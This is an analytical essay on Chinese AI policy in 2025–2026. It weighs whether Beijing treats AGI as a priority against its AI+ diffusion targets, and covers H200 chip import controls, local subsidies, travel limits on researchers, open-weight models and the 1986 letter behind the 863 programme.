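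### What Xi told the Politburo in April 2025

AI is the only frontier technology to which the Politburo has devoted two study sessions, according to UDN. The second came a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. Johnson regards Xi's speech at that session as a tacit endorsement of AGI. He argues that Xi gave equal weight to frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment. His evidence includes a phrase he translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势).

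Johnson added the word "decisive". *Xianji* (先机) is a chance that someone takes before others do, and a plainer translation would be "get in early and gain an edge". "Decisive" brings to mind the belief, common in American AI labs, that a short lead in AI could settle the whole competition, whereas Xi's phrase could equally apply to an industry such as electric cars.

Johnson also leaves out part of the speech. A Xinhua account of Xi's statements on AI from July 2026 quotes three instructions in a row: to make full use of the whole-nation system, to stay self-reliant and to "stress application" (突出应用导向). Johnson discusses the first two at length but does not quote the third, which weakens his claim of equal weight. Xi also said that China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, which supports Johnson, since it shows that Xi was not telling researchers to stop at applications.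 But Xi's call for a concentrated national effort was about chips and basic software.

### The AI+ targets and what they measure

Four months later the State Council issued the AI+ opinions, which cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The best-known part calls for use of AI agents and smart terminals (devices such as phones and computers with AI built in) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The opinions give no percentage for 2035, and Arcesati describes the goal for that year as ubiquitous deployment.

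English-language coverage often presents these figures as a share of the economy, which is misleading. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Scott Singer's 2025 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes deploying applications across 90% of wide swaths of the economy. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy at Nankai University, explained at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the targets refer to the rate at which agents and terminals spread. A factory could raise that rate by buying AI-equipped laptops for its whole staff, without changing how it makes anything.

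The targets are percentages of an unspecified base, which could be people, households, firms or devices, and the choice makes a large difference. MIIT, the industry ministry, counted more than 100 million smart terminals shipped in the first half of 2026. At that pace, supplying new ones to 70% of China's 1.4 billion people would take about five years. If using a chatbot on an old phone also counts, the country could be much closer to the target.

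Arcesati regards the percentages as aspirations that no official can be held to in practice. She writes that the central government uses them to show Party cadres and companies where to direct their efforts. They still have practical effects, as Chongqing's more ambitious local targets show. AI+ has strong support on the three-degree scale because it comes with dated goals, however loose, and instructions to every ministry and province.

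Johnson sees a reference to AGI in the same document. He translates one phrase as "AI-native enterprises" (智能原生企业) and explains that such firms have operating logics rooted in general intelligence. The Chinese phrase literally means "intelligence-native enterprises" and does not include *tongyong* ("general"), so the reference to general intelligence comes from Johnson's explanation.

Gong told the Davos audience that AGI is missing from the text because the government, which understood its importance, had simply chosen to emphasise the spread of AI. He was speaking to foreign investors on a panel moderated by a presenter from the state broadcaster CGTN, so he had some reason to make Chinese policy sound unthreatening.

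### The Five-Year Plan and the statements that followed

Johnson published his article before China adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, and the plan contains better evidence for his view than any he had. In Qian's translation, one sentence encourages innovation in multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence and tells officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside industry-specific ones. Qian argues that by listing AGI separately from general-purpose models, the drafters treated it as something other than a versatile chatbot.

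Qian is right that the drafters evidently meant something more than existing models, but the separate listing does not show how much more, or whether they had human-level ability in mind. In the sentence on large models, the drafters add that "high-value application scenarios" should drive the models' deployment and improvement. Qian also points out that the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

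According to Xinhua, the 13th five-year plan included the term "AI", the 14th made new-generation AI one of seven areas for frontier research, and the 15th ordered the full implementation of AI+. By this account, the main change in 2026 was from treating AI as a scientific frontier to using it everywhere. If Xinhua had wanted to advertise a new national AGI programme, it would probably have mentioned it there.

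The statements that followed in 2026 were mostly about applications:

- The government's annual work report in March asked for faster adoption of smart devices and agents, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan*. It also asked for large-scale commercial use of AI in key industries.
- In August Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT, said that the ministry would let application lead technical innovation throughout the 2026–2030 plan period, Beijing Daily reported.
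- On 9 October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued opinions on "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth through advanced technology. They repeated the order to implement AI+ in full and listed future industries to prepare for, including quantum technology, fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence. AGI is not on that list.
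- On 16 October Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that reviewed the progress of AI+. It told officials to use real deployment to pull technical innovation along.

The newspaper that reported the October meeting also interviewed Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee. He wanted China to put application first and warned against pursuing only pure theory or racing to build models with more parameters. Pan does not speak for the ministry, but his view is close to the official wording.

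Xi's own speeches are harder to classify. On 8 July 2026 he told a national science conference that the rise of AI rested on breakthroughs in neuroscience, cognitive science, computing and mathematics. He added that the situation was both spurring China on and pressing it hard, according to UDN. Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think (习 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*). A leader who asks that has probably heard the arguments about AGI, but none of his four proposals mentioned it. They concerned open innovation, safety, cultural diversity and global governance, and he called on governments to keep AI under human control at all times. On China's own record, he cited the AI+ initiative and a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, according to HK01's *習近平出席世界AI大會*.

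Beijing has also begun to treat frontier models as a security matter. On the day of the October cabinet meeting, the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to its list of restricted exports, according to 联合早报's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. The ministry warned that attackers could use such technologies against critical infrastructure and defence systems. It exempted anything already published or released as open source. An export restriction shows that a government values or fears a technology, but it does not fund or direct anyone to build AGI.

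Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, spoke at an AI+ industry conference in Beijing in December 2026. He promised breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms, and "forward-looking arrangements" for brain-inspired intelligence and world models, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The Chinese-language report, 每日经济新闻's *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (2026), does not contain the term AGI either.

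The verbs in these texts are a useful guide to the state's priorities. For chips and algorithms, Wei uses *gongjian* (攻坚), a military term for storming a fortified position. The October opinions call on officials to "fully implement" AI+. Wei would only "arrange ahead" for world models, and the Five-Year Plan asks officials to "explore" paths to AGI. The wording does not itself allocate money, but funding follows roughly the same order.

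| Goal | What the state has committed | Degree of priority |
|---|---|---|
| High-end chips and basic software | A concentrated national effort, large planned subsidies, limits on foreign chips | Mobilisation |
| Wider use of AI | Dated targets, instructions to every ministry and province, cabinet review | Strong support, close to mobilisation |
| General-purpose large models | Local funding for computing power, data and algorithms; industry ministry planning | Support |
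| Embodied AI, brain-inspired AI, world models | Places on lists of future technologies, research programmes, local competitions | Support, mostly at an early stage |
| AGI by name | A clause in the Five-Year Plan, some city programmes, research grants | Mention in national plans, with limited support from cities and research funders |

### Why analysts read the same texts differently

Johnson argues more broadly that frontier research and widespread use of AI are "inseparable pillars" of one strategy. Use brings growth and political legitimacy, he says, which sustain the research, and the research gives China AI that it controls. On this view, Beijing doesn't have to choose between applications and AGI, and its heavy emphasis on AI in factories and phones is not evidence against an AGI programme.

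The first half of Johnson's argument is persuasive. Chinese officials do connect use and research, and the October 2026 cabinet meeting made the connection explicit. But they put use first and expect it to drive research. Such a policy funds research that factories, hospitals and phone makers can use. It gives laboratories no particular reason to work on continual learning or automated AI research, which Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek considers the way to AGI but which have no obvious customers yet. The argument is also difficult to test. If spending on frontier models and spending on applications both count as evidence that China is pursuing AGI, it is hard to imagine a Chinese AI policy that would count against that claim.

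Hannas and colleagues come to a similar conclusion from different evidence. They call AGI a goal of the national government, and their main example is Wuhan. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform. Its aim, in the CSET translation, was "autonomously controllable AGI" (自主可控通用人工智能). In Chinese policy *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) normally describes technology that China can make and control without foreign suppliers, so a translation such as "self-reliant general AI" would sound much less like a plan for machines that think independently.

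The platform's immediate purpose was to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. By September 2024 the AI computing centre behind the project was reportedly serving 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 applications. All of that would suit a programme for spreading AI. According to Hannas and colleagues, Wuhan is different because the developers expect the system to become general by learning from real-world use. They present good evidence that researchers such as Zhu believe this, but the evidence that the Party leadership does too is much weaker.

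Embodied AI causes much of the disagreement. Brookings treats it as the physical side of a strategy for putting AI to use, alongside robotaxis, delivery drones and smart glasses. It argues that state policy steers firms towards adoption and physical integration, and it names Liang and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than its American rivals. Hannas and colleagues see embodied AI as part of China's route to AGI. Qian's account could reconcile the two views. She suggests that many Chinese scientists regard embodiment as a path to AGI, while the state probably funds it because the workforce is shrinking. If she is right, Beijing could end up paying for a good deal of AGI research without having made AGI a priority.

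Arcesati, writing before lawmakers adopted the Five-Year Plan, expected it to concentrate on self-reliance and the spread of AI. She was largely right, though she did not anticipate the clause on AGI. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "pilled" is internet slang for converted. She adds that how often AGI appears in official documents is a poor measure of how hard China is pushing at the frontier, because laboratories can do the relevant work under other names. Qian's description fits the documents better than the competing ones. It allows for the AGI clause in the Five-Year Plan, which people who see only a policy for spreading AI tend to overlook, and it does not treat every reference to general-purpose models as evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI.

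The 60-billion-yuan national AI industry fund nevertheless bought into DeepSeek, which says it is pursuing AGI, in 2026. MIIT counts the fund among its achievements in supporting AI and wants it to draw private capital into the industry. The investment therefore fits an ordinary industrial policy, but it still supports DeepSeek, which can spend the money on its own goals. The State Council opinions of October 2026 go a little further in principle. They allow officials to turn a company's research project into a national one if it meets a strategic need, and they allow private firms to lead national research tasks.

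### How far AI+ has got

Chinese officials are doing what the AI+ initiative asks. In late 2025 MIIT and seven other departments issued their measures for manufacturing. *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元，工信部：让更多智能好物摆上货架* (陈, 2026) reports the results that Wei presented in October 2026. The ministry had mapped out more than 1,000 valuable uses of AI across 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicine, and had published 285 model cases. It had also introduced over 5,000 companies to possible suppliers or customers, helped to build more than 500 industrial datasets and promoted over 100 AI agents for industry.

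Most of these figures count what officials did, and a catalogue of 1,000 uses is weak evidence of how many factories have adopted them. The adoption rate is more informative. Wei said that more than 30% of manufacturers "above designated size" were using AI. Xinhua's English report calls these "major" manufacturers, but the category normally includes any industrial firm with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (roughly US$3 million), so it includes many fairly small companies. If nearly a third of them are making serious use of AI, that is impressive.

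It is difficult to tell whether they do. Wei did not explain how much AI a firm must use to be counted in the 30%, and a single camera that checks for faulty parts may be enough. He also gave no figure for the period before the manufacturing initiative began, so the 30% does not show how much the policy added. The figures come from the ministry that runs the programme and has an interest in its success. The 30% also cannot be compared with the 70% target, which measures the spread of agents and smart terminals rather than the share of manufacturers that use any AI.

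In December Wei presented much the same figures again. The core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan, the same as the ministry's estimate for all of 2025, and there were more than 6,600 AI companies, the same as the June count. The figures were little evidence of progress since the summer, although headlines that month reported a new milestone.

Singer predicted in September 2025, a week after the State Council published its plan, that the effort would fall short. He starts with Internet+, the campaign of the mid-2010s that spread mobile payments, food delivery and other online services. Beijing announced what it wanted, and local governments and private investors supplied the money. At the time China was gaining an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, and its share of world equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Many projects failed, but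 enough succeeded to transform the digital economy.

Singer expects the same approach to work less well for AI, for two reasons. One is that less money is available. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025 and was US$4.7 billion in the second quarter, the lowest in a decade. Local governments were too deep in debt to make up the difference. The other is that AI takes longer to put to use. A payment app worked as soon as people installed it, so companies needed capital mainly to find users. A hospital needs months or years to fit AI to medical routines, regulations and existing computer systems, and few investors will wait that long.

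The argument about money has held up less well than the argument about technology. DeepSeek's funding round showed that capital was available again in 2026, but much of the new money went to companies that build models. Singer was mainly worried about the slow and expensive work of fitting AI into other businesses, and that worry still looks justified. Even the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, acknowledged in December 2026 that scattered uses and high deployment costs were holding back adoption. Scattered uses are costly because a supplier that solves a problem for one steelworks often has to start again at the next. In October Wei promised low-cost solutions that companies could copy, which suggests that the ministry sees the same problem.

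Singer's prediction may prove impossible to settle, because the 90% target is so vague. In 2030 officials could choose a generous definition, count everyone with an AI phone and announce success. Arcesati suggests a better measure, the growth in output per worker in each industry. The Party centre adopted a related standard in its October 2026 opinions, which make a large rise in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) the core sign that its policy is working. AI+ could therefore meet all its adoption targets without meeting that standard.

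## Where the firms' goals and state policy conflict, and where they agree

The planners behind AI+ want higher output per worker, and Liang Wenfeng wants a system that can develop its own successor. Both goals are easy to endorse in a speech, but they compete for resources, since a chip that is training an experimental model cannot run a hospital's chatbot at the same time. Who gets the chips, money and researchers, and on whose terms, is therefore better evidence of a conflict than what either side says.

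### Why a laboratory and the state want different chips

Liang has named computing power as the main gap between China and the United States. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌Waves, he said that DeepSeek's difficulty had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. He estimated that the best Chinese models needed about twice as much computing as the best foreign ones because of weaker designs and training methods, and about twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. Together, these meant that a Chinese laboratory needed roughly four times the computing for the same result. The figure is probably out of date, because DeepSeek's later V3 and R1 models were unusually efficient. It still helps explain why Chinese laboratories want the best chips they can get straight away, since they had fewer chips than their American rivals and, by his estimate,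 got less out of each one.

The state wants chips too, but it wants Chinese companies to make them. Nvidia orders bring Huawei no revenue, and the US government can cut off the supply. Chinese chipmakers hold 41% of the domestic market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, according to an IDC estimate in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some local governments try to raise that share. Beijing's city government refunds 40% of the cost of renting Chinese-made computing power and 30% for foreign computing power, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*.

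DeepSeek has partly adopted the state's goal of building a domestic hardware ecosystem. The company has been allotted 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, but ChinaTalk reports that Liang told investors his larger competitors needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said his main reason for buying from Huawei was to support the domestic ecosystem. This is an odd priority for a laboratory that turns down most work unrelated to AGI, and Liang may be seeking goodwill or protecting DeepSeek against losing access to foreign chips. He expected CUDA, the software that ties developers to Nvidia, to lose its hold. But he was only cautiously optimistic about training models on Huawei's chips, which his investors asked about more than anything else.

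Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, does not share DeepSeek's goal of building AGI. According to Qian, he contrasts China's focus on practical development problems with an American pursuit of AGI that he considers philosophical. His views probably had little effect on how many chips Huawei allotted to DeepSeek, since any supplier short of chips would supply its largest customers first.

### Beijing's handling of the H200

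The clearest conflict has been over Nvidia's H200, an older processor that is still better for training than the Chinese alternatives. Washington barred its sale to China until December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved customers. The Commerce Department formalised the change in January 2026. It limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity American customers received and required independent testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

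Beijing then limited firms' access to Nvidia's H200 chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in mid-July that Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries were still negligible. The Information reported the same month that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the firms to favour Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model).

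This compromise is sensible on paper, since laboratories would get foreign chips for the task where Chinese ones are weakest, and Huawei and its domestic rivals would get the steady business of serving users. In practice, the laboratories received very few foreign chips. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's American allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for import approval.

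That is a very large stockpile by Chinese standards. American Affairs estimates that Guizhou, a province with more than fifty data centres, has AI computing capacity equivalent to about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about a quarter of the capacity of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The H200 calculates at about the same speed as the H100 and has more memory, so the chips in Hong Kong have more than twelve times Guizhou's capacity.

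Chinese firms wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (US$900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American rules, with a combined list price above US$35 billion.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company no longer shipped licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason, so it is unclear whether Beijing, Washington or Nvidia ended the shipments. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports at that point.

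Two days later Washington restricted Chinese developers' main way around the shortage, which was renting Nvidia computing power in overseas data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. A new Commerce Department rule requires licences for such rentals above the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Moonshot trains its models on rented computers and prefers overseas providers. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A person who knows its operations said the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall.

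The big platforms responded by moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, as Beijing has long wanted. Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its budget, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (US$4.2 billion, according to Mint's *China's AI race*) on Nvidia chips that year. But Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and the American rules also make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the new rule, "It sets everyone back in China." The switch to domestic chips is largely a result of American policy, and it is slowing the laboratories' releases.

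### Who pays for general models

Chinese AI spending is large except by American standards. Nvidia sold US$107.6 billion of data-centre products worldwide in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice what Alibaba had committed to cloud and AI hardware over three years. Licensed chips sold to Chinese customers accounted for US$2.4 billion of Nvidia's total, or about 2%. That figure understates Chinese spending because it leaves out domestic chips, rented overseas capacity and the unofficial market, but those are unlikely to close the gap.

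Chinese public money does not close the funding gap with American firms. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest US$500 billion in American data centres over four years. The same week the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly US$140 billion) for the AI industry, from chips to applications. Both figures were statements of intent. The national AI industry fund is much smaller, at 60 billion yuan, and provinces that want a share usually have to contribute their own money.

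Local governments support model developers mainly through computing vouchers. When a firm rents time in a data centre to train a model, the city typically pays 30% to 60% of the bill. A standard voucher is worth between US$140,000 and US$200,000, according to American Affairs, and Hangzhou has offered up to US$1.1 million. These sums matter to a small company but much less to Moonshot, which recently dropped a US$150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Business Times. Hangzhou's largest voucher would have covered less than 1% of that deal.

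Public funding is often more generous for applications than for models. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. The city also offers up to 50 million yuan for foundation models. But HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, which summarises a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, reports that the much less prosperous city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in a single robot maker, UBTECH, to bring its robots into local car supply chains. Chen and Rithmire count more than 2,000 government investment funds, which have put trillions of yuan into industries such as semiconductors and robotics.

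Some state spending helps both the firms pursuing AGI and the state's push for applications. Since 2022 the NDRC has run a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which sends computing work from the crowded coast to data centres in provinces with cheap power. These centres can be used to train a laboratory's general model or to run a bank's customer-service bot.

The central government pushes local officials to spend more, but in July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Singer similarly worries, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, that uncoordinated competition between local governments will waste a good deal of money. Companies are becoming more cautious too. Reuters' sources expect Chinese cloud providers' total AI investment to slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the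 company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

General models therefore depend mostly on private money, which helps founders with unusual goals. DeepSeek could ignore the subsidies for industrial applications because its parent hedge fund funded it. A start-up without such a parent has more reason to pursue those subsidies.

### Travel limits on researchers

In 2026 the state has tightened its control over researchers more than over any other resource. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly only advised AI executives against visiting the United States. By May 2026 government agencies were requiring some leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Nuclear scientists and executives of state firms have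 faced similar limits for years. In the AI industry, officials decide whom to restrict by how important they think each person is to the country, not just by seniority or employer.

In September officials extended the travel approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). This is not an outright ban, and it is unclear whether the families of everyone on the list need approval.

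Separate State Council (国务院) rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. Officials can stop citizens who have broken export-control or technology-trade rules from leaving the country if their conduct may endanger industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). He added that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how Beijing applies the rules.

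These travel limits partly serve a laboratory's interests. DeepSeek wants above all to keep its team together, and a researcher who needs permission to fly to California is harder for an American company to hire. But the limits also make recruitment harder. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that engineers with international ambitions may go abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. The limits can keep a researcher in China, but they don't control what that person works on or prevent a move from DeepSeek to ByteDance.

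The state can also act against a company that has already left China. Manus, which makes AI agents, began there and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for US$2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the purchase, and the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. Beijing then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. This security policy directly hurts start-ups that need large sums to train models, because they lose American investors.

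### What the state can and cannot compel

China's internet regulator, the CAC, can keep a chatbot off the market until it approves the service. By early 2026 it had recorded more than 1,177 registrations of generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them from bodies with state links, according to HBS AI Institute. China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", but they do not apply to models that a developer has not offered to the public. The regulator therefore has strong influence over a chatbot's answers and launch date, but much less over research inside the company. ByteDance, which depends on consumer products for its income, has more to lose from a delayed launch than DeepSeek, which nearly closed its own consumer products.

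The CAC can also investigate firms. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that the regulator was checking DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion that they had passed users' requests to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Few details are public, and the suspicion may prove unfounded. If it is correct, the firms' wish to use a stronger model conflicted with the state's wish to keep Chinese users' data in China.

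Access to stronger models matters to Chinese developers because they can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says it has seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's next flagship model is late partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. So far the pressure against distillation has come from American companies, but a Chinese regulator could add to it.

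Broader laws give the state access to companies. China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Party organisations to operate inside them, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Officials could probably use these laws to learn what a laboratory was doing or to obtain a model, but not to make it solve continual learning, because nobody knows how to do that.

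Most of these levers work better for stopping an activity than for starting one. Regulators reined in Alibaba after years of official favour, and Beijing undid the Manus sale, but neither case shows that officials can make a company do original research. The import licence may be the most useful lever for steering a laboratory. Officials decide which firms may import H200 chips and have already said that they want the chips used for training. They could also reserve the chips for a particular kind of research, though there is no evidence that they have done so.

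### AGI research as AI+ work

Laboratories can avoid much of the conflict by describing their research in the state's terms. The clearest example is the Shanghai Innovation Institute's "self-evolving closed loop", which trains a model on records of how its own agents use tools.

A ministry would see this as a way to make better agents, which the AI+ initiative aims to put into wide use. To an American laboratory, it looks like an early form of recursive self-improvement, especially since the institute says the system also designs new neural networks. However, the institute's count of new designs does not show that any is better than those already in use. According to Qian, the institute built its account around *nengdongxing* (能动性), which she translates as agentic capability, and around the AI+ adoption targets.

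Qian writes that other state-backed laboratories interpret the AI+ initiative creatively to justify research aimed at AGI, particularly on agents and AI for science. Academics at leading universities also publish reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing, public data and scientific research. A funder who wants agents still gets them, but research with no early use, such as continual learning, is harder to justify this way.

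The firms' AGI goals and state policy fit together more easily in robotics. Local governments have paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, partly under human remote control. Cities hope to build a robotics industry, and researchers who think intelligence needs a body get data they could not afford to collect themselves. Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group has open-sourced a "universal brain" for robots and presents it as a step towards AGI.

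### Revenue and data from wide use

If AI+ persuades more firms to use AI, some of their money should reach the laboratories. After R1 came out in early 2025, many Chinese companies and government offices connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. But DeepSeek benefits less from this than it might appear, because the models are free to download and it earns nothing from customers who run them on their own servers. Its business income comes from customers who pay for API access to models it hosts.

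In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that it would take in US$562,027 a day, or about US$205 million a year, if it charged R1's prices for everything its models processed. Its actual revenue was much lower, because the chatbot was free, the V3 model cost less than R1 and the company gave discounts at quiet hours. Liang gave investors a figure for 2026 business revenue, apparently in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and thought that enough growth could soon produce a net profit. A profit would help DeepSeek survive without new investors, but the revenue is small beside the roughly US$7 billion that the company raised in June.

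Using a model also produces data, but again mostly for whoever hosts it. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's model on its own machines normally sends no data back to DeepSeek. Alibaba is better placed to collect data because it sells cloud services as well as models. Wu argues that as AI spreads into the physical world, each interaction can help to refine the model. If he is right, AGI laboratories have a reason to want the same wide adoption that the State Council wants, though his argument also favours Alibaba's cloud business.

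### Open weights

DeepSeek's interests and the state's agree most on free models, though these may cost the firm some income. Releasing them brings a firm users, outside developers and a reputation that helps with hiring. The state benefits because a steelworks or a county government can run a capable model without a licence fee or a foreign supplier, and Hangzhou's reward for open-source releases shows that officials see this benefit. Free models also suit the future that Liang described to investors. He seemed to assume that AI, and eventually AGI, would be open. The United States would keep its lead in capability for now, ChinaTalk reports, while China would supply the world with cheap machine intelligence, much as it does manufactured goods.

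The agreement on open releases might not survive a much more powerful model. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Beijing has started to treat large models as a security matter. The commerce ministry's proposed export restrictions exempt technology that is already public, which protects current open releases. Yet officials control the foreign travel of researchers whose companies are free to publish their models. One plausible explanation is that researchers know more about training the next model than others can learn from a finished one. If officials came to think that published models also gave too much away, DeepSeek would have to choose between its promise to publish and the government's wishes.

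| Resource | Firm's interest | State's interest | Who prevails at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | The best Nvidia hardware, at once | A Chinese chip industry, with few foreign imports | The state, with American rules pushing the same way |
| Chips for inference | Enough supply at a low price | Chinese processors | The state, as far as domestic factories can meet demand |
| Money | Funds for research that has no customers yet | Industrial applications, robots and chips | Firms decide how to spend private money; officials decide what to subsidise |
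| Researchers | Freedom to recruit, travel and keep teams together | Know-how that stays in China | The state on foreign travel; firms on research topics |
| Public products | Quick release | Registration and control of content | The state |
| Research agenda | Freedom to pursue AGI | Results that industry can use | Firms, more easily when the work also fits AI+ |
| Customers and data | Paying users on the firm's own servers | Wide use, on any server | Both when the firm hosts the model; mainly the state when customers run free copies |
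| Open weights | Users, reputation and outside developers | Cheap adoption without foreign suppliers | Both, so far |

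## How a firm's goal could become a state priority

Officials impose their decisions on companies through import licences, travel permits and registration rules. But for a laboratory's goal to become a state priority, researchers and founders have to influence the Party centre. Chinese scientists have done this before, most famously in 1986.

### The letter behind the 863 programme

On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to China's leaders about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme that Ronald Reagan had announced three years earlier. They argued that research on that scale would put the United States far ahead in many technologies, and asked for a Chinese programme to keep up in a few chosen fields. The letter reached Deng Xiaoping through his son-in-law, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.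 On 5 March Deng wrote on it that the matter needed a prompt decision. Officials worked out the details with panels of experts, and in November the leadership approved a plan worth about 10 billion yuan over fifteen years. The programme took the name 863 from the year and month of the letter.

All four scientists had worked on China's nuclear weapons or satellites, so Deng had good reason to trust them. They could also point to a foreign programme that already had a budget, and they asked for a sum Deng could grant without taking much from anyone else.

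Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek could point to American spending too, but a serious attempt at AGI costs far more than the 863 programme did. In a single funding round in 2026, DeepSeek raised about five times the programme's entire fifteen-year budget, not adjusted for inflation.

Even this successful appeal did not lead the state to concentrate on one goal. The 863 programme covered seven fields, including biotechnology, lasers and new materials, and paid for a great many separate projects. On the scale of mention, support and mobilisation, it was generous support. ChinaTalk describes a similar result for the state's later AI "megaproject", which had about US$300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

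### Lectures and meetings with the leadership

Scientists now have a more regular way of reaching China's top leaders. The Politburo holds periodic study sessions, at which an outside expert lectures and Xi Jinping then speaks. Gao Wen of Pengcheng Laboratory lectured at the first session on AI, in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second, on 25 April 2025. Qian regards Zheng's lecture as the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence in Beijing.

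By Qian's account, Zheng understands AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it, instead of merely processing data. In July 2025, at China's most important AI conference, he described systems that take a general objective, break it into tasks, carry them out and use the results to correct their own behaviour. This is a modest form of self-improvement, because the systems do not design their successors.

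It is much harder to tell whether Zheng changed anyone's mind. Official accounts of study sessions normally record only that the lecturer explained the subject and offered suggestions. Party staff choose the topic and the speaker beforehand, so an invitation mainly shows what they wanted the leaders to hear about. Xi's instructions at Zheng's session were about chips, basic software and applications. The Five-Year Plan included embodied intelligence, which fits Zheng's views, but the government's work report had already named it an industry of the future in March 2025, a month before he spoke.

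Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a discussion of the draft work report on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 was not yet famous, so the invitation must have been based on the company's earlier work. On 17 February Liang joined other business leaders at a meeting with Xi.

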